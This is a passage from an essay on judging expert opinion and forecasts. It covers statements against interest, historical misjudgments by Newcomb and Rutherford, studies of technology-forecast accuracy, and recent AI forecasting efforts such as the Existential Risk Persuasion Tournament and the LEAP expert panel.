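The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy.

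The signatures are evidence about different questions. Hinton's is partly an expert's opinion about what superintelligence might do. Prince Harry's shows only that he wants a ban, and he is no better placed to judge that question than any other citizen. The statement gathered more than 100,000 signatures, but that is only about one person in 80,000 worldwide. The institute's own poll of 2,000 US adults is more useful for judging public support. In that poll, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute had an interest in that result too, so a similar result from a pollster with no position on the ban would be stronger evidence.

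### When a statement goes against the speaker's interest

Bentham gave extra weight to opinions that go against the speaker's interest, and likelihood ratios show how much extra they can deserve. Suppose the engineer who built a device would call it reliable 98% of the time if it is and 70% of the time if it is not. An outside reviewer, who knows less but has no stake in it, would do so 60% and 30% of the time. Someone who starts at 50% should respond like this:

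| Speaker | Says it is reliable | Says it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who built it | 58% | 6% |
| The outside reviewer | 67% | 36% |

The engineer's praise is weaker evidence than the reviewer's, but her criticism is much stronger. She would almost never criticise a device that worked, because she would know it worked and want people to buy it. This is why the laboratory staff at Theranos were good witnesses. They knew more than the directors did, and speaking out exposed them to lawsuits.

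When the heads of AI companies warned about extinction, many people took it as a statement against interest, since manufacturers do not usually say that their products might kill everyone. But such a warning may also be good for business. It implies that the product is extremely powerful, which may attract investors, and it can encourage regulations that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Nolan's account of Anthropic at least shows that a company can give such warnings and still succeed commercially, since Anthropic built itself around fear of AI and is now worth $1 trillion.

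This reply shows that the executives might have signed even if they thought the risk was small, which lowers the likelihood ratio of their signatures. It does not show that the warnings are false or insincere. It also applies less well to some signatories, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI and had no AI company of his own to promote.

The 2023 statement did not commit anyone to anything. The 2025 statement called for a ban that would have stopped the leading companies from pursuing one of their main goals, so an executive who signed it would have been speaking much more clearly against their own interest. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed in 2023, but none of them had signed the new statement when it appeared. This is only weak evidence that they thought a ban was unnecessary, because they had a strong reason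 not to sign, whatever they thought about the risk.

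## How well experts have foreseen new technologies

An expert can be honest, independent and have no stake in a technology, and still not know how it will develop. An engineer who has built batteries for thirty years knows how today's batteries behave in the cold, but he may be no better than a baker at guessing how far an electric van will go on one charge in 2040.

### When experience produces good judgment

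Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that experts' competence depends partly on the task. He held that experts need a task on which expertise can develop, as well as knowledge, suitable psychological traits, the skill to make hard decisions and good strategies for making them. He reviewed earlier research and found real skill among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts.

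*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) tried to explain such differences. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had long studied the good instincts of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but they agreed that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. For example, some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Their work meets both conditions because the infection has early signs and a nurse soon finds out whether she read them correctly.

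People who make long-range forecasts of new technologies get little feedback, and what they are forecasting is hard to predict. Someone who makes a twenty-year forecast at the age of 30 learns the result at 50, and then has time for perhaps one more before retiring. A weather forecaster gets more feedback in a week. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that forecasts of temperature and rain were highly accurate, and that accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. More feedback would not necessarily improve technology forecasts, because experience can teach people accurately only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

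Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if an investor predicts that a battery company will succeed and then puts $100 million into it, the investment may help cause the success that seems to confirm the prediction.

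Kahneman and Klein write that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and have trouble telling which are which. A battery engineer, for example, gets constant feedback on the cells in his laboratory, and the confidence he gains there may carry over to his forecast for 2040. His confidence is therefore weak evidence that the forecast is right.

These conditions apply to intuition, but experts can also calculate. A physicist who has never seen anyone try to build a machine may still be able to show that it cannot work. Even so, scientists whose physics was sound made two of the most famous misjudgments in the history of technology.

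### Newcomb on flight

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb declined to give a plain yes or no, but he predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry "nothing heavier than an insect". He went further in an essay he wrote after Samuel Langley's flying machine failed a trial in October 1903, which he later reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903.

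Newcomb's main argument was geometrical. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. A machine small enough to fit in a watch-case might lift a button, but a large enough copy could not lift itself. Newcomb also thought that nobody had found a way to land at flying speed, and that any engine failure in the air would be fatal.

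The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with roughly the square of speed, so the larger machine can carry its doubled load by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb knew that speed mattered and said that a fast enough wing could bear any weight. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that designers could change the model instead of enlarging it. His law therefore did not rule out human flight. The rest of his case depended on guesses about engines, materials and landing, and an astronomer had no special knowledge of those subjects. He still considered his case as complete a demonstration as physics could offer.

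Newcomb limited his conclusion to long flights using known materials, machinery and forces. He allowed that a substance a hundred times as strong as steel might change things, but the Wrights needed only wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. Their first flight covered just 37 metres, too short to disprove his conclusion. Five years later he was still unconvinced, according to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908). After Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's demonstration as a famous authority's mistake.

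### Rutherford on atomic power

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later, a nuclear reactor was running in Chicago.

*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, quotes more of the report in *The Times* and defends Rutherford. He was discussing what happened when a new accelerator fired protons at atoms. He said that a proton might release much more energy than it carried, but that on average nobody could expect to gain energy this way. He was right about proton beams of that kind. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a hit releases 100 times the proton's energy but only one proton in a million scores a hit, you get back a ten-thousandth of the energy you put in.

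The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) left out this qualification. It printed a cable under the words "A theory exploded", which reported that experiments had proved the hope of releasing atomic energy to be moonshine, with no mention of protons. Within two days, the opinion had failed to meet Bentham's condition that it reach the listener accurately.

Even so, Rutherford made his moonshine remark as a general claim, and it was wrong. That same autumn, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, which have no electric charge and so can enter a nucleus without being repelled. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford already suspected neutrons might work, and that he played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says that he feared the release of this energy before people had learned to live in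 peace. If Jenkin is right, the remark is weak evidence about Rutherford's foresight, because he was hiding what he suspected.

Rutherford's field also had few stable patterns to learn from. He had opened a similar discussion when the Association met in the same city in 1907. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report on the new discussion, said that physical science now differed almost completely from that of the nineteenth century.

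### What famous mistakes can show

The writer Arthur C. Clarke discussed both men in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and drew a general rule from cases like theirs. He held that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong.

The rule results partly from how such claims are tested. One success proves a scientist's claim of possibility right or a claim of impossibility wrong, but even a century of failure settles neither, since somebody may still succeed. So even if scientists were equally good at both kinds of judgment, the record would keep gaining refuted claims of impossibility and very few refuted claims of possibility.

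Correct dismissals also make dull reading. In the same writings on flight, Newcomb mocked a plan to bring rain to Texas by exploding dynamite in the sky. He also dismissed the idea of making a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin shell, because no known material could withstand the outside air pressure. Both judgments have held up, but hardly anyone quotes them.

We therefore can't learn how often experts err from a collection of their famous errors. Suppose that eminent scientists have dismissed 2,000 inventions. They made 100 mistakes if they were right 95% of the time, and 1,000 if they were right only half the time. Either number is enough to fill a book. The book would look much the same in both cases, so it has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the wristband advertisement with its thirty names.

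Famous successes are also picked for how they turned out. In 2014 the press celebrated Isaac Asimov's 1964 forecasts, but Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, knew of no study that had counted how many were right and how many were wrong. To estimate an error rate, researchers need a set of forecasts chosen without regard to their outcomes.

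### Studies that count hits and misses

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that knowing a technology helps people predict its future. It does not quite show that an ordinary person could have done as well, because the non-experts whose predictions survive may have been unusually well informed, and some may have been repeating what experts had told them. The experts may also have attempted harder questions.

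Wise also found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. So an engineer who correctly foresees a cheap long-range van may still be wrong about how it will affect town centres. Wise's results also count somewhat against Clarke's rule, because predictions of no change were no less accurate than predictions of change. However, expecting no change is a milder claim than calling something impossible.

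In 1967, the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a famous list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) assessed these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (as in "What were they thinking?"). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

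About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included the widespread use of computers in business and television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. The probability they had in mind is unclear, but for a separate list of "less likely" innovations they would have accepted odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they gave the original hundred an even better chance. If so, their calibration, meaning the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen,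 was very poor, because they expected about twice as many inventions as arrived.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but experts predicted a larger number of events that eventually happened. They conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to predict events too late as too early.

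Kott and Perconti report that study's success rates as 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if its error was no more than 30% of the time horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be wrong by three years and a two-year forecast by about seven months. The longer forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors.

Kott and Perconti's own study is much more encouraging. They took 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in the fields they knew, mostly rating them true or false. Average accuracy was 76%. It was 87% for technologies that gather or process information, such as sensors, and 65% for physical ones, such as guns, armour and vehicles. It fell to 50% for weapons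 that hit targets within direct sight.

### Why the results differ so much

A long-range forecast had a 14% chance of success in one study and a 76% chance in another, largely because researchers set such different standards:

| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | It had happened or was in the process of happening | Under 50% |
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | Judges rated it "Okay" or better on average | About 45% |
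| Events up to 10 years ahead | It happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Events 11 or more years ahead | It happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Military technologies for 2020 | A working version existed somewhere by then | 76% |

Kott and Perconti's standard was generous about timing. A weapon did not have to arrive near 2020, so one that some army already had in 2005 counted in full. They were stricter with forecasts that something was possible if research went well, removing the condition and judging the forecast as a flat assertion.

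To judge how much the forecasters knew from these percentages, we also need to know what share of the things they might have predicted came true. Suppose that 10% of the innovations people were discussing in 1967 had arrived by 2000. Being on Kahn and Wiener's list would then have raised an innovation's chance from 10% to 45%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7. If 30% had arrived, the ratio would be only about 2, and if 45% had, the list would be no better than a random selection. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled other experts about the same innovations at the time, so we have no baseline.

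Vague wording makes the scores even less certain. Albright's judges tended to agree about satellite broadcasts and to disagree about forecasts such as new techniques for keeping fit. They also knew how the century had turned out, which made it easy to interpret a loose forecast as describing what actually happened. One of the top-rated forecasts was for cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". A reader in 2002 would think of the internet and optical fibre, but a reader in 1967 might have pictured something quite different.

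Selection can raise the scores too. Kott and Perconti searched the literature systematically, but they left out forecasts that were too vague to judge or had no clear date. This was sensible, but it means that the 76% applies only to forecasters who were willing to be specific. They also remark on the novel's uncanny accuracy, but a novel whose weapons never appeared might have been harder to find twenty-seven years later.

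An army can also make its own forecasts come true by funding the technologies it predicts. Kott and Perconti report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to valid and promising directions for research. But a direction counted only if people were still actively investing in it, so a forecast could count as a success because the forecasters had persuaded funders to invest.

Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that nobody predicted, which they consider a more serious limitation. A forecaster who names ten inventions and gets eight right scores 80%, even if the list leaves out the forty inventions that mattered most.

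### Panels of experts

Since the late 1940s, organisations have tried to improve on the forecasts of single experts with the Delphi method, invented by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A panel of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously. The organiser then tells them how the group answered and asks them again, usually for several rounds. Anonymity should stop anyone from deferring to the most eminent panel member.

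RAND invented the Delphi method and later published a severe critique of it, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974). After examining about 150 studies, Harold Sackman concluded that the method was unreliable and that institutions should stop using it until it had been scientifically validated. He found considerable evidence that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers. The questions tended to be vague, and panellists answered complicated ones with snap judgments.

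Sackman also thought that Delphi panels produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Suppose ten engineers predict when a battery will reach some milestone, and their first answers range from 2030 to 2070. The organiser tells them that the middle answer is 2045, and in the next round they all choose years between 2042 and 2048. They now look much more certain, even though they have learned nothing new about batteries.

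Sackman admitted that he had not proved most Delphi results wrong, because his critique was mainly about method. Kott and Perconti describe one panel that did fairly well. In 1981 it considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. This is only one small study, but the panel also predicted what would not happen, so its score did not come from simply predicting that everything would happen.

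### Expertise or trends

The most consistent finding is that forecasts about computing and information have been more accurate than others. Albright found this, as did Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues found it for computers and robots. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper, a trend anyone could see in 1967. Newcomb and Rutherford had no comparable trend to follow, because nobody had yet flown a powered aeroplane with a person aboard or drawn useful power from the atom.

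If this is right, much of an expert's foresight may consist of knowing a trend that a novice could look up. The expert's endorsement would then add little for someone who has already seen the graph. This fits Wise's finding that specialists did no better than other people, as well as research in other fields where the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgment with simple formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and less accurate in only 8, largely because they used weak cues consistently.

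Computing forecasts may also have succeeded because more of the things people imagined doing with computers came true, in which case anyone who kept saying yes would have scored well. If 60% of computing proposals succeeded, forecasters who were right 80% of the time had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7. In a field where 10% succeeded, forecasters who were right 40% of the time would have had a ratio of 6, and so would have shown more foresight. The studies do not rule out this explanation, and Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are far from obvious.

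Trends also become less useful over long periods, which may partly explain why long forecasts do worse. Suppose the price of a battery has been falling by about 20% a year, but the future rate could be anywhere from 15% to 25%. The highest possible price would be almost twice the lowest after five years, and twelve times the lowest after twenty. This assumes that the trend continues, which it might not if the battery needs a metal that is running out.

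An expert could still add to what a graph of past prices shows. The battery engineer may know that the chemistry is close to its physical limit, or that a factory has just solved a problem that was holding back the whole industry. These studies don't show that such knowledge is useless, since most of them compared forecasts with outcomes and not with what a novice would have predicted from the same graph. Mizrahi's general claim that expert opinion is weak evidence would need that comparison too.

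A fair test would give specialists and laypeople the same precise questions and the same data, ask for probabilities, and keep every answer until the results were known. Forecasting tournaments on artificial intelligence have recently begun to do much of this. The baker can run a small version herself by looking up the trend in batteries and then asking the engineer what would speed it up or stop it. If he can tell her only that batteries keep improving, his answer adds nothing to what the graph already showed her.

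## What forecasts of artificial intelligence since 2022 show

Since 2022, specialists, skilled forecasters and laypeople have answered many of the same precise questions about artificial intelligence, often with probabilities, and researchers have kept their answers so they can be checked. AI has also advanced so fast that some predictions could be checked much sooner than the forecasters expected.

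### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts in these fields or superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered up to 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

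By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows how much probability each group had given to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
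| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so less. They gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were unrelated, we could multiply these ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But unexpectedly fast progress in language models probably explains all four, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than one.

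On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, but a general habit among experts of expecting progress in their own fields would have produced the same pattern.

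Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. This gap suggests that expertise and forecasting skill both improve accuracy, though the participants may also have worked harder on their answers than the public did. Most of the studies of older technology forecasts lacked this comparison with laypeople.

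However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so their success doesn't mean that extending a trend would have predicted the olympiad result. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had argued that AI experts might be able to foresee progress because long-run trends in research are often regular. If that is right, the tournament's experts could have made more use of the trends.

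The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend.

The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust, but the most accurate participants were as worried about the risks to humanity by 2100 as the least accurate. Knowing who best predicted test scores in 2024 therefore doesn't settle the chance of a catastrophe in 2090. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking accuracy on AI milestones six months to two years away, but calls extending such methods to distant questions an open problem.

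### A monthly panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute compared with the heads of AI companies, began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly surveys for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which drew answers from 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The researchers sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and twelve of the experts had been on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

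Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and there are prizes for accuracy. The prizes depend on proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A simple example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has probability *p* but reports *q* expects a score of

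$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only if *q* equals *p*. A panelist who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of 0.16 for reporting 20% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. This gives scored forecasts an advantage over open letters and interviews, where a person may gain by exaggerating.

The panel still depends on who agrees to join. In the first survey, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups, the main results hardly changed, but weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the lab employees who joined were unusually optimistic, for instance, giving them more weight would make the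 sample less representative of opinion at the labs.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven such problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

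Many of the optimists cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The pessimists tended to ignore or dismiss such claims from companies. One expert instead quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems. Others argued that these problems need new concepts, unlike olympiad questions, which can be solved with known techniques.

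On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* puts the number of agents at 10,000, and Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says they took 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of encroaching on his work, which the company denied. The dispute matters little for the panel's forecast, which required only substantial help from AI.

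Forecasting websites had asked similar questions, but each defined success differently. On Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) asked whether the next solution would come from AI. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) required an AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Manifold, where people bet with play money, had *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* was a betting market on the official award.

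| Source | When | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | July 2025 | AI solves a problem in 2025–2029 | 31% |
| LEAP, median expert | Aug–Sept 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps by 2027 | 10% |
| LEAP, median expert | Aug–Sept 2025 | The same by 2030 | 20% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | AI solves the next problem to fall | 38% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | AI solves a problem by the end of 2027 | 27% |
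| Metaculus | June 2026 | AI does so independently, with publication, before 2030 | 26.5% |
| Solflare | June 2026 | The Clay Institute awards a prize before 2028 | 13% |

None of these forecasts reached 50%, and several were made less than four months before the announcement. The websites' forecasts were higher than the panel's, but some were also based on more recent information. The Metaculus figure of 26.5% came from only 17 people. The May question on Manifold had 2028 in its title, but the market closed at the end of 2027, so its traders may not all have been betting on the same thing.

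The exact resolution rules matter even more for the panel's question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution announced in September 2026 therefore can't count before September 2028, and the official answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no.

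Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, had noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% should score very well, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline. The median expert's 10% was too high under the rules but looks low as an estimate of what AI would achieve.

Mayland said that Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast more than anything else, so he had to judge whether Hassabis was exaggerating. Hassabis had an obvious interest as the head of a company, but an insider with an interest can still have good information. He was nearly right about the timing, although a rival company found the solution, while the Clay Institute's president, who had no such obvious interest, was much too pessimistic.

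### How much one event shows

The Navier–Stokes result can favour one forecast over another, but it does not prove that a forecast of 10% was wrong, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 30%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 3 and our confidence in the higher forecast should rise to 75%, whereas if it does not happen, our confidence should still be 44%.

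A longer record would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events, and eight of them happen. That result is about 500 times as likely if each event had a 40% chance as if each had a 10% chance. But the events in AI forecasts are rarely unrelated, since one improvement in the models can raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading together.

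The Millennium Prize forecast, like the famous mistakes of Newcomb and Rutherford, gets attention because its result was dramatic. To judge the panel's calibration, we would have to count its forecasts with less dramatic results too.

### Forecasts that events overtook within weeks

In late 2025, the panel's median expert also predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

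This was less of a leap than it sounds because, as a reader commented under the report, the test had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two, which was still wrong by a wide margin, but the difference was only about three problems.

The other case concerns time horizons. The research group METR uses these to rate AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. When the panel began a survey on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. At the rate the experts expected, the time horizon would double roughly every seven months.

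The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and was close to the other two forecasts. The forecasters had allowed eight months for a change that appeared in less than three weeks. The date partly reflects when METR tested the model, though, so progress may have been less sudden than it appears.

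The panel raised its estimates of AI's impact slightly between 2025 and 2026. Among members who answered in both years, the experts' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and agriculture is a 9. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasters who already expected rapid progress

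Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a very different set of forecasts. The AI Digest, a website about AI, had asked its followers to predict what would happen in 2025, and 421 people took part. About three-quarters had worked in AI or studied it, most of them for five years or less. Half of all participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

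These people were plainly not a representative sample of anyone but the AI Digest's readers. They nevertheless predicted several test scores well:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
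| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Part of their success came from timing. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so respondents who knew about it had a much smaller increase left to predict. The survey's respondents were also forecasting one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had forecast two or three.

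People who expect rapid progress do not necessarily understand AI better. Among them, those who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than the others. Optimists will seem accurate in any year of rapid progress, so their accuracy in 2025 alone doesn't show whether they would also have noticed a slowdown.

The respondents' largest error was on revenue, where even these enthusiasts predicted only about half the actual figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting value, when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. In contrast, they greatly overestimated how many people would worry about technology. Someone who trusted their forecasts of mathematics scores would therefore have had little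 reason to trust their forecasts of markets or politics, where they had less data.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers several times, and its results show how much a question's phrasing can affect forecasts. In the 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

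The date forecast for machines being able to do all occupations was 69 years later than the date for all tasks, even though an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had found a similar gap, with 45 years for tasks and about 120 for jobs. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, while "occupation" makes them think of a doctor or a teacher. Whatever the reason, a headline that AI researchers expect machines to overtake us by 2047 depends on the wording of the survey question, which most readers never see.

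How people are asked for a probability can affect their answer even more. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million.

One LEAP question described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress in AI by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. On average, respondents predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". LEAP's own researchers, Murphy and colleagues, first misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and the earlier comparison with the heads of AI companies presented the figure the same way.

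Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the group will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should give 23% as the expected share for "rapid", but only the second thinks that "rapid" might win. A candidate's expected share of the vote differs from the chance of winning the election in the same way.

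The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* contained the same mistake, and the institute revised both texts after readers explained it. The format is still useful because, although nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward people who predicted them well.

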